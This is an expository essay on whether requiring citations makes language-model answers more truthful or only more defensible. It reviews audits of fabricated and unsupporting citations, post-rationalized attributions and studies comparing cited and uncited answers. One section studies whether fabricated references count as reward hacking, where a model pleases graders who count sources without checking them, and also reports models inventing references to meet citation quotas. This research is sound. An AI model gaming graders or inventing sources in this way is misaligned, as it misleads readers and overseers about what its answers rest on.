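# Does requiring citations make language model answers more truthful or only more defensible?

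## What a citation requirement asks for, and how truth differs from support

A large language model writes text by predicting likely continuations, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Many developers respond with a citation requirement, which is an instruction, training signal or output format that obliges the model to attach a source to its factual claims. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found 28 papers on the practice from 2023 and 96 from 2024. Commercial products now routinely cite sources. OpenAI's web search tool for developers puts inline citations into answers by default, and OpenAI tells them to make the links visible and clickable.

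Developers want answers that contain fewer falsehoods and that readers can check. A system can make its answers checkable without making them any truer.

### Four questions about one citation

A team at DeepMind built GopherCite, a model that answers questions from web pages and backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings". Its evidence was a page about the drink, which gives the company's slogan as "it gives you wings". *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports that human raters marked the answer as both plausible and supported, even though it is false.

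A reader of such an answer can ask whether the source exists, whether its text supports the claim, whether the model drew the claim from it, and whether the claim is true. The Red Bull page exists, and the raters accepted that it supports the claim. Nobody established whether the model drew the claim from the page, and the claim is false.

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest of these to check. A fabricated citation refers to a work or page that does not exist, and software can prevent this when the developer supplies the documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a feature that does so, and in May 2026 its *Citations* page described the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer may still lead to the wrong passage. An unsupporting citation refers to a real source that does not back the claim, and these are common even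 where fabrication is rare. In the audit in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three models answering open biomedical questions gave 4,649 citations to real papers and trials. Of these, 37.4% fully backed the claim, 46.7% backed part of it, and the rest pointed to the wrong paper. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar gap in research reports by 14 models. Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the models, but the share of claims that passed a check against the cited page ranged from 24% to 77%.

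A cited source supports a claim if the source, read by itself, backs it, whereas citation faithfulness is whether the claim depended on the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document backs the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then attaches a page that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization. The result looks the same as if the model had used the page, so the reader cannot tell which happened.

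Faithfulness matters for truth because a page cannot have corrected a claim it did not influence. Menick and colleagues said they did not try to guarantee that GopherCite's quotation was the reason for its answer. But when Anthropic (2025) announced its citation feature, it promised references to the "exact sentences and passages" that Claude "uses to generate responses".

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on the page it cites. In TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to draw out false answers, a claim counts as true if it describes "the literal truth about the real ...". Whether a supported claim is also true depends on how reliable its source is and how well the source suits the question, because a claim that follows its source closely repeats any errors in it.

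These properties do occur separately in practice. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 761,495 citations from ten search-equipped models. It rated 30.6% as misrepresenting the cited page and 27.1% as coming from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. It also rated 5.1% as citing a page whose purpose clashed with the user's, such as an advertisement for a factual question. If the three faults were independent, 0.42% of citations would be expected to have all of them, and 0.42% did. Checking that a page supports a claim therefore reveals very little about whether the page is a suitable source. Suitability is only a proxy for truth here, since the type of source doesn't determine whether a page is correct.

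### Attribution and verifiability

Two well-known standards for sourced writing deliberately separate support from truth. One is "attributable to identified sources", a framework for machine-written text that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". Suppose P gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 at the release passes even though P doesn't state his age, because the listener may calculate it from the dates. A statement can pass even if P is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgements about factuality and leave source quality to other measures.

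The other standard, Wikipedia's verifiability policy, is older and governs human writers. An editor who is certain that something is true still may not add it until a reliable source has published it. The policy used to put this as "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". Wikipedia's essay *Verifiable but not false* rejects the reading that truth doesn't matter on Wikipedia. The policy requires sources to have a reputation for checking facts, a safeguard that Rashkin and colleagues' test lacks. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia for their audit of four search engines that write answers, but their definition keeps only the support condition and drops the requirement that sources be reliable.

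GopherCite shows how hard it is to make a support rating also measure truth. Menick and colleagues told their raters not to count an answer as supported if they knew it was false. The raters still passed the answer "wings", along with the claim that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, for which the evidence was a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On TruthfulQA as a whole, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The underlying Gopher model, without citations, had scored 21.2% for truthful and informative answers, so it is hard to read these figures as a gain in truth. TruthfulQA is adversarial, and the gap between support and truth should be smaller on ordinary questions.

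### Measuring support

Liu and colleagues defined the two measures that most later work uses.

Citation recall = (statements that their cited sources fully support) ÷ (all statements about the world in the answer)

Citation precision = (citations that support the statement they are attached to) ÷ (all citations in the answer)

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts toward precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Citation coverage is a simpler measure, the share of statements that have any citation, whether or not it supports them.

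Liu and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence cites no source. The second, about an exoplanet image and the Pillars of Creation, cites two, but one supports only part of the sentence and the other supports none of it. The third cites one source, which fully supports it. Citation coverage is 2/3, while recall and precision are both 1/3. These scores would be the same even if the cited pages were wrong.

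High scores are also easy to get. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both measures with a model that checks whether one text implies another. They then used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answer left out much of the information needed to answer the question. Gao and colleagues therefore score correctness separately, and Schreieder and colleagues recommend that every evaluation in the field do so.

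### Four ways to impose the requirement

The simplest way to require citations is to ask for them from a closed-book model, which has no search or supplied documents and must produce titles, authors and dates from what it learned in training. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that none of ten models from seven providers produced formal citations unprompted, so any references that appear, real or invented, are there because the prompt asked for them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that a fabricated reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who does not check. Graders seldom look references up, so this could matter in post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text that teach it to follow instructions and give answers that graders rate highly.

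Most current systems use retrieval instead. They fetch documents by search or from a database and give them to the model before or while it answers, and the model cites them as it writes. In the basic version that Gao and colleagues tested, the model receives five 100-word passages with an instruction to cite them. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide gives developers more detailed instructions. The model should cite only retrieved sources that "directly support the cited text", must never invent source identifiers, and should rely on high-quality domains. These rules cover whether a source exists, whether it supports the text and whether it is of high quality, but they address truth only through the choice of domain.

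A developer can also let the model write its answer first and have a second step search for a matching page for each sentence. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, because the search happens after the claim is written. (*C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that traces the sources of a finished answer from signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns.) Gao and colleagues compared this method with retrieval on ambiguous factual questions, using the ChatGPT model of early 2023. The closed-book answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, and the retrieval answers contained 40.4%. Citation recall, which measures support, was 26.7% for the closed-book answers and 73.6% for the retrieval answers. Few results separate support from correctness as clearly, even though the correctness measure is crude, since it looks for exact strings, and the questions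 drew on Wikipedia, which such models have largely absorbed in training.

Finally, a developer can force citations through training or through the output format. GopherCite used both. It was trained to give answers that a second model predicted human raters would prefer, and the researchers had asked those raters to consider support when choosing between answers. Its software also limited the model's quotations to text that appears in the retrieved page. Anthropic's citation feature splits the supplied documents into sentences and returns the location of each cited passage. Such formats ensure that the cited passage exists, but not that every claim has a citation. Anthropic warns developers who use its feature to extract data that some values may come back without one. Its sample document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." If the document said the grass was purple, the feature could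 return an accurate citation for a false claim.

### What each answer predicts

If a citation requirement makes answers more truthful, the same model answering the same questions should make fewer false claims with the requirement than without it. Gao and colleagues hope that a model that has to cite passages will follow them and so make fewer errors. The model might also drop claims for which it finds no source. If the requirement only makes answers more defensible, more claims will have a source, and recall and coverage will rise while the rate of false claims stays about the same. Both effects can occur together, in which case their relative size matters.

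In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited a page in 84.7% of its responses, the lowest rate of the models compared, and was 93.7% accurate. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its responses and was 85.0% accurate. How often a model cites is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy, but this comparison can't settle whether requiring citations makes answers more truthful, because the models differ in many other ways.

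An invented ledger shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 false. Under a citation requirement it drops 15 of them, ten true and five false. The other 85 divide like this:

| Invented example | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| False | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 19 | 85 |

Sources now support 66 of 85 claims, or 77.6%, and the share of true claims has risen from 80% to 82.4%. Counting false claims makes the improvement look larger, since they fell from 20 to 15, but part of that fall comes from saying less. Dropping 15 claims at random would have removed three false ones on average and left the share of true claims at 80%. Answer coverage, the share of questions or of true and relevant claims that the system still delivers, has fallen to 70 of the original 80 true claims. When a model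 drops all its claims on a question, the result is abstention, meaning that it declines to answer or reports that it found no adequate source.

The ten claims that are true but unsupported may not be due to carelessness. Menick and colleagues observe that if no page denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, a truthful answer has nothing to quote. Their other example is the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting it would require a list of every president's occupations.

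The overall rate of falsehood follows from the table by an identity:

P(false) = P(supported) × P(false | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(false | unsupported)

Of the 66 supported claims, 6 are false, so P(false | supported) is 9.1%. Of the 19 unsupported claims, 9 are false, so P(false | unsupported) is 47.4%. The identity weights these rates by each group's share of the 85 claims and gives 0.776 × 0.091 + 0.224 × 0.474 = 0.176, which matches the total of 15 false claims in 85.

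In this ledger, a supported claim is much more likely to be true than an unsupported one, so support is some evidence of truth, and a developer could use it to delete the unsupported claims. But this works only while sources for false claims are hard to find. Suppose the model searches harder and finds a supporting web page for five of the nine false, unsupported claims. The share of claims with support rises from 77.6% to 83.5%. The answer still contains 15 false claims, and the share of supported claims that are false rises from 9.1% to 15.5%.

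## Asking for citations when the model cannot look anything up

A closed-book model cites from memory, so the main danger is that the work it names does not exist. For example, in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a customer relationship management technique. The model returned a 2010 article with four authors, a journal, and volume, issue and page numbers. The article does not exist, although the journal is real, at least two of the surnames belong to real marketing researchers, and the title resembles that of a real paper. Niimi suggests that the model merged several genuine entries into one.

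### Why references are easy to write and hard to remember

A model is trained on so many reference lists that it learns their format well, along with which surnames, journals and title words go with a topic. It can therefore fill in every part of a reference plausibly, even when the parts don't all belong to the same work. To recall a real reference, the model must have stored that specific combination of names, title and year, because no rule connects the combination to the topic.

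Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model which predicts text well must invent some facts of this arbitrary kind. Their result covers calibrated models, whose probabilities for pieces of information match how often those pieces occur in real text. Leaving out small correction terms, the bound is:

rate of invented facts ≥ (share of training facts that appear exactly once) − miscalibration

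The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to facts that are not in the text. Most of what it produces in their place is false, because it cannot distinguish the true candidates from the far more numerous false ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one without post-training) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

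References should be easier for a model to get right than birthdays. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear many times in training text, in other papers' reference lists, on their authors' CVs and in indexes. Their bound therefore doesn't make invented references inevitable. They suggest that models may invent references because they lack the capacity to store so many details.

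Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, develop that idea. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the stored facts overlap, and recalling one also brings up traces of others. In their account the model recalls a fact only if its signal exceeds this interference:

s(f) > 1/√N (approximately)

Here f is how often the fact appeared in training, and s(f) is the strength of the stored signal, which grows with f. N is the number of dimensions available for facts, which grows with model size. A famous paper has a strong signal, but the signal for an obscure one may fall below the threshold, leaving the model with only general information about the topic.

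To test this, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. They scored every reference field by field. For the 16 models in their main analysis they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The fitted constants α and β set how much each factor matters. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. This is good evidence that both matter, but weaker evidence for the theory of overlapping storage, since other theories could produce the same curve.

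Individual papers follow a similar pattern. Niimi collected 100 references from GPT-4.1 on twenty computer science topics and found that the model reproduced references to papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. In *GhostCite* (2026), the references that models repeated most often were to famous works such as U-Net, a widely used method for image analysis. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that titles and first authors become more accurate as a paper's citation count rises, but years do not, apparently because the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active.

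By contrast, *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) asked models questions based on computational linguistics papers and found that the papers behind false answers had almost the same citation counts as those behind correct ones. Answering a question based on a paper is a different task from recalling its title and authors, which may explain the conflicting results.

### What the request itself changes

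Weak memory explains why a model often has no real reference to give, but not why it gives a reference anyway. In November 2026 Naboulsi reported an experiment that put the same questions to the same models with and without a request for citations. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any of the models.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but obscure ones, and 100 ask about something that does not exist, so they have no correct citation. Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. The checkpoints come from three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family has one base model and three post-trained versions.

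Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. The first prompt was the bare question. The second added a request for at least two academic citations. The third asked for at least three substantive paragraphs without mentioning sources, because longer answers could contain more invented references simply by having more room for them. The fourth said that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.

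Software looked up each cited work in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search examined the ones it could not confirm. An answer counts as fabricating if at least one of its references is invented. For the post-trained checkpoints, the estimated shares were:

| Prompt | Corrected analysis | Registered analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 34.2% | 31.7% |
| Longer answer | 45.5% | 44.7% |
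| At least two citations | 73.7% | 57.2% |

The registered analysis accepted every reference that the software confirmed. Naboulsi checked 20 of those references by hand and found that eight were fabricated. The language model then re-examined 6,852 of them and classified 26.8% as fabricated, which produced the corrected figures. The registered figures are smaller but still show a rise of 25.5 percentage points when the prompt includes a request for citations, and a gap of 12.6 points over the prompt that specifies only length.

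In the base models, by contrast, the request lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%. Base models often ignore instructions, and the share fell because these models mostly stopped citing when asked to cite, not because they were more careful. Across all four prompts, only 5.3% of answers from the 13-billion-parameter base model contained any citation, compared with 76.3% for the final version of the same model.

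Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but at first ran only twelve, and later added three more. In the refit on all fifteen, asking for citations raised the share of answers with an invented reference from 35.2% to 74.9% in post-trained models, almost the same as before. The share also rose in the new base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from 47.8% to 71.7%, although it had fallen in the other three base models. Naboulsi has no explanation for this difference. The refit therefore supports the rise in post-trained models, but the fall in base models can't be taken as a general rule.

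Part of the rise comes from models giving more references, each of which could be invented. Across the twelve checkpoints, the average went from 0.87 per answer to 1.48 when the prompt asked for citations. In the fifteen-checkpoint fit, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Holding the number of references constant cut that factor to 2.28. Because the request also changes the number of references, 2.28 doesn't measure a separate effect, but the drop suggests that much of the harm comes from the additional references.

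The results by type of question point the same way. These are raw shares of answers with an invented reference, with base and post-trained checkpoints pooled:

| Question concerns | Bare question | At least two citations | Longer answer | Uncertainty permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| An obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| No real work | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

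The request did the most harm on well-known works, where the models had the best chance of remembering a real reference. A likely reason is that it demanded at least two references, so a model may recall the famous paper correctly and then invent another. The experiment did not test this.

A prompt that permitted uncertainty reduced fabrication for every type of question, and the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. But that prompt did not ask for citations, so the experiment doesn't show whether permitting uncertainty would still reduce fabrication if the prompt also required a citation for every claim.

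The absolute percentages are less reliable than the differences between prompts. Naboulsi was the only person to label references by hand. In a check of 150 of them, the automated process caught 78% of the invented references, and 78% of the references it labelled as invented were in fact invented. The automated judge also became more likely to label references as invented partway through the work, although tests found no clear sign that this favoured one prompt over another.

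The measure also checks only whether an answer's references exist, not whether its other statements are true. One invented reference makes an otherwise correct answer count as fabricating, while an answer full of false statements passes if its references are real. The experiment shows that a citation requirement can add a new kind of falsehood, the false claim that a certain work exists. It does not show whether the requirement made the rest of the answer more or less accurate.

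### Reward or obedience

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. When a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none, so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess.

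Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and the model that is 20% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by guessing. Abstaining becomes the better choice.

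The incentive could be worse with references, because a model loses nothing by inventing one if its grader never looks it up, whereas a benchmark at least marks wrong answers wrong. Naboulsi calls this explanation reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

Naboulsi built a simple preference model to see what such a grader would favour. Its inputs were four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the venues looked. It had no information on whether the works existed. Naboulsi trained it on answers from one set of models and tested it on 3,600 pairs from another. It scored the post-trained answer higher than the base model's answer in 85.8% of pairs.

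Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, and in 856 of those the preference model had no preference. A grader that rewards answers for having more sources would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. The test doesn't support the idea that convincing-looking references fool such a grader. And because Naboulsi built the grader for the experiment, the results can't show that the people and models who graded these systems in training behaved the same way.

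A model could produce the same results by following instructions, even if training never rewarded fabrication. A compliant model asked for two citations will write two even if it can't look anything up. The prompt for longer answers rules out length as the cause, but Naboulsi accepts that it can't show whether the model fabricates citations because it follows instructions or because training rewarded fabrication. Distinguishing the two would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

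A third possibility is that models learn to cite while they have a search tool and keep doing it when the tool is missing. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The newer models cited far more. The share of references that were fake rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% for the largest Qwen model, but the number of fake references per response rose in all four pairs. The paper conjectures that the newer models' habit of citing came from training with search, but it reports no experiment to test this.

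Naboulsi had registered a prediction that, if confirmed, might have supported the reward explanation. If training rewards fabrication, the increase from one stage of post-training to the next should be steepest for obscure works, which exist but which the model can't recall. The increase was large for every type of question and no steeper for obscure works. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so not finding one was weak evidence against the prediction. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated increase was slightly less steep for obscure works.

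The timing of the rise also fits instruction-following better than reward. In the three original families, between 60% and 68% of the increase had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and no grader scores its own attempts. The next stage, which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, added another 12 to 16 points. Reward could account for that smaller step. The last stage added almost nothing. Instruction-following is the simpler explanation for most of the effect, though graders who count sources may well have increased it.

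In another registered test, Naboulsi examined whether a model's internal activity distinguishes invented references from real ones. Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on general true and false statements and then applied it to references. It scored 0.43, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the main registered version of the test failed. A probe trained directly on references scored 0.89 on references from other questions. The activity therefore contains some signal about whether a reference is real, at least in the 8-billion-parameter model that Naboulsi had the resources to test instead of the planned 70-billion-parameter one.

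A model cannot necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. *GhostCite* gave twelve models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to judge, and eleven were right less than half the time. Asking a model whether its references are real is therefore a poor safeguard.

### Commercial and newer models

Naboulsi's checkpoints have at most 72 billion parameters, and none is a closed commercial model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the cross-model audit of March 2026, covers ten commercially available models, mostly small or mid-sized. It checked 69,557 references in four academic fields against three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

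These figures overstate how often the models invented references. The audit classed 58.3% of the unmatched references as probably real papers with errors in the details, and a separate check confirmed 71 of 75 such references. Counting them as real lowers the range to 9.3%–23.8%. However, some of the audit's prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from, which probably lowered the totals. When the models had to recall papers themselves, 55.0% of references were unmatched for "seminal" work and 74.1% for recent work. The difference fits the account of memory above, since recent papers have had less time to appear in training text.

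The prompt behind those two figures limited the models to citing papers they were confident exist, but also required them to list at least eight. These instructions conflict whenever a model can recall fewer than eight papers, and the results suggest that the models often put the quota first.

The audit's control condition does not support its conclusion that models never cite unless asked. None of the 3,030 control answers contained a formal citation, but the control prompt had told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references. The result shows that models obey a ban on citations, which is useful for anyone who would rather have no references than invented ones. It does not show what models do when the prompt doesn't mention citations. In Naboulsi's experiment, 67.7% of answers to the bare questions contained a citation, although many of those questions were about particular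 works and so invited one.

The best figures for stronger models come from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked each model to supply it without web search. Overall, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. The newest model came out in May, so the study does not cover the frontier models of late 2026. The test may also be harder than ordinary use, because 50 of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference.

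Models often named a real paper but got its details wrong. When the paper existed and an identifier led to it, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time, but the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model typically gave the correct first author and invented the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses and got every field right in 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of complete accuracy, at 54.6%. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers supported the passages.

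Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, mainly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Among the references it supplied, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined in fewer than 3% of its responses and fabricated references in 13.0%. The researchers did not sample every model equally, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that Opus 4.8 often declined without reliably doing so when it would otherwise have fabricated a reference.

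## Asking for citations when the sources are supplied

A model that is given documents has real works to cite, so invented references are a smaller problem and the effect of requiring citations on accuracy is easier to isolate. The test is whether the same model, given the same questions and documents, answers correctly more often when it has to cite than when it doesn't.

Most people are in a position to make only a different comparison, between a search product that cites web pages and a chatbot that answers from memory without citations. These systems differ in two ways at once. If Y is the share of correct answers, the gap between them is a sum:

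Y(documents, citations) − Y(closed-book, no citations) =
[Y(documents, citations) − Y(documents, no citations)] + [Y(documents, no citations) − Y(closed-book, no citations)]

The difference in accuracy between a product that cites retrieved documents and a plain chatbot combines the effect of requiring citations with the effect of retrieval. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right without documents, 80% with documents, and 76% with documents and a citation requirement. The cited product scores 16 points higher than the plain chatbot, even though the citation requirement lowered accuracy by four points.

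The comparison can also make citing look worse than it is. On "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's closed-book answers contained 18.6% of the expected claims, while its cited answers, written from five retrieved passages, contained 12.0%. They read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model, so the passages alone could explain the difference.

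### The two-by-two design

An experiment can separate the effect of supplying documents from the effect of requiring citations only if it tests models with and without documents, and in each case with and without a citation requirement. Few experiments cover more than two of these four conditions.

*MagTrace* (2026) varies retrieval in a system that collects findings on magnetic materials from the physics literature, while requiring every version to cite papers. The citations scored 0.425 closed-book and 0.812 after a single search, on a measure of whether the cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. Among citations with a readable abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time closed-book and 5% after a search. This improvement comes from retrieval, although a user comparing a search product with a chatbot might credit the citations.

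Two experiments varied the request for citations without supplying sources. Naboulsi checked whether the references existed but not whether the rest of the answer was true. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) asked models to draw on a named source such as Wikipedia, rather than give a full reference, and scored the answers.

Three other papers compare cited and uncited answers to questions about supplied material: *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) and *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the newest models and told every model to quote its sources.

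| | Citations not required | Citations required |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Gao and colleagues; Naboulsi; Weller and colleagues | Naboulsi; Weller and colleagues (source named only); *MagTrace* |
| Documents or clips supplied | Zhang, Bai and colleagues; Yeginbergen and colleagues (probably); Yan and colleagues | Zhang, Bai and colleagues; Yeginbergen and colleagues; Yan and colleagues; Gao and colleagues; Zhang, Chen and colleagues; *MagTrace* |

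Only a study that appears in both cells of the bottom row can answer the question directly.

### Long documents

Zhang, Bai and colleagues set 1,000 questions and summarising tasks in English and Chinese, each with a long text. In the uncited condition the model received the text and the question. In the cited condition the researchers numbered every sentence of the text, added one worked example, and asked for an answer that cited sentence numbers. They then removed the citations and had GPT-4o grade the answers for accuracy and completeness. Their measure is

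correctness ratio = (score with citations ÷ score without citations) × 100%

A ratio below 100% means that the model did worse when it had to cite. All seven models they tested fell below it:

| Model | Score with citations | Score without | Correctness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.6 | 78.3 | 99% |
| Mistral Large | 73.6 | 76.4 | 96% |
| GLM-4 | 73.7 | 77.2 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.0 | 65.5 | 95% |
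| GPT-4o | 69.4 | 78.2 | 88% |
| GLM-4-9B | 62.3 | 70.8 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 60.2 | 86% |

(The ratios appear to be averages over five groups of tasks, so they can differ slightly from the quotient of the two scores.)

The loss depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o kept 95% of its score on questions about a single document but only 75% on summaries of government reports. These ratios show that the cited answers were less accurate, less complete or both. They don't show that citing added false claims, because a summary loses marks for what it leaves out even if every sentence in it is true.

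Besides the citations, only the cited condition had numbered sentences and a worked example. The researchers attribute the loss to the format, which differs from the examples the models saw in post-training. That is plausible, and if so, the loss could shrink as developers train models to cite. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are not a guide to current systems.

To test the role of training, the researchers built 44,600 examples of questions about long texts, with answers that cite sentences. They trained two small open models on these examples, and trained the same two models on the examples with the citations removed. This time the models trained to cite scored higher, with a correctness ratio of 107% for the Llama model and 109% for the GLM model.

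This is the best evidence that citing can improve answers, but the gain depends on the baseline. The GLM model trained on cited answers scored 70.4, against 65.6 for the same model trained without citations. The developer's ordinary chat version of GLM did about as well as the cited model, scoring 70.8 without citing anything. The result for Llama is more favourable, with the cited model scoring 71.7 and the ordinary version 60.2. Much of the average gain comes from the government reports, where the ratios were 116% and 128%. Without that task, both averages would be about 104%.

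### Three ways of enforcing a quotation

Yeginbergen and colleagues built FullCite, a system that requires a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. They tested it on two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, and enforced the requirement in three ways.

With prompting, the model only receives the instruction. With constrained generation, software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, and inside a quotation it allows only words that continue a passage in the document. With the third method, called "posthoc", the model writes its own quotations along with the answer. If a quotation is slightly wrong, software then replaces it with the most similar passage in the cited document but leaves the claim unchanged.

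The questions come from BioASQ, a biomedical set; ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields; and ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that Gao and colleagues also used. Factoid questions ask for a short fact, such as a name.

| Questions | No citations | Prompted | Repaired | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, factoid | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BioASQ, list | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
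| BioASQ, summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| BioASQ, yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| ExpertQA, list | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ExpertQA, summary | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |
| ExpertQA, yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| ASQA | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |

This supports citing, at least in biomedicine, but less strongly than it first appears to. The researchers don't state which of the two models produced these scores, or confirm that the "citation-free" runs had the documents. If those runs did not have them, part of the gain came from retrieval.

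The scoring is another weakness. Except on the yes/no questions, answers are scored by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. If the reference is "The drug does not raise the risk of stroke", the false answer "The drug does raise the risk of stroke" scores 94%, because it lacks only one word. The true answer "Stroke is no more common in people taking it" scores 11%. Gao and colleagues rejected ROUGE for their Reddit questions because it reflects correctness poorly.

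This flaw may favour cited answers. A model that quotes a biomedical abstract is likely to use the abstract's vocabulary, and an expert who wrote the reference answer from the same literature may use it too. Overlap can then rise without any change in what the answer asserts. The effect would be larger if the quotations stayed in the answers during scoring. Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed citations before grading, but Yeginbergen and colleagues don't mention doing so.

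Another reason for caution is that the BioASQ factoid score was ten points higher for the repaired answers than for the prompted ones, even though repairing a quotation can't make the claim before it any truer. This gap could be due to random variation or to the fresh attempts the software makes when a citation is invalid. It is as large as much of the apparent gain from citing.

Yes/no questions avoid the problem of word overlap, but the prompted models often answered them with "yes" or "no" and cited nothing. Their citation rate was 35.6% for BioASQ and 52.5% for ExpertQA. The high prompted scores therefore measure the effect of an instruction to cite, which the models often ignored, rather than the effect of citing.

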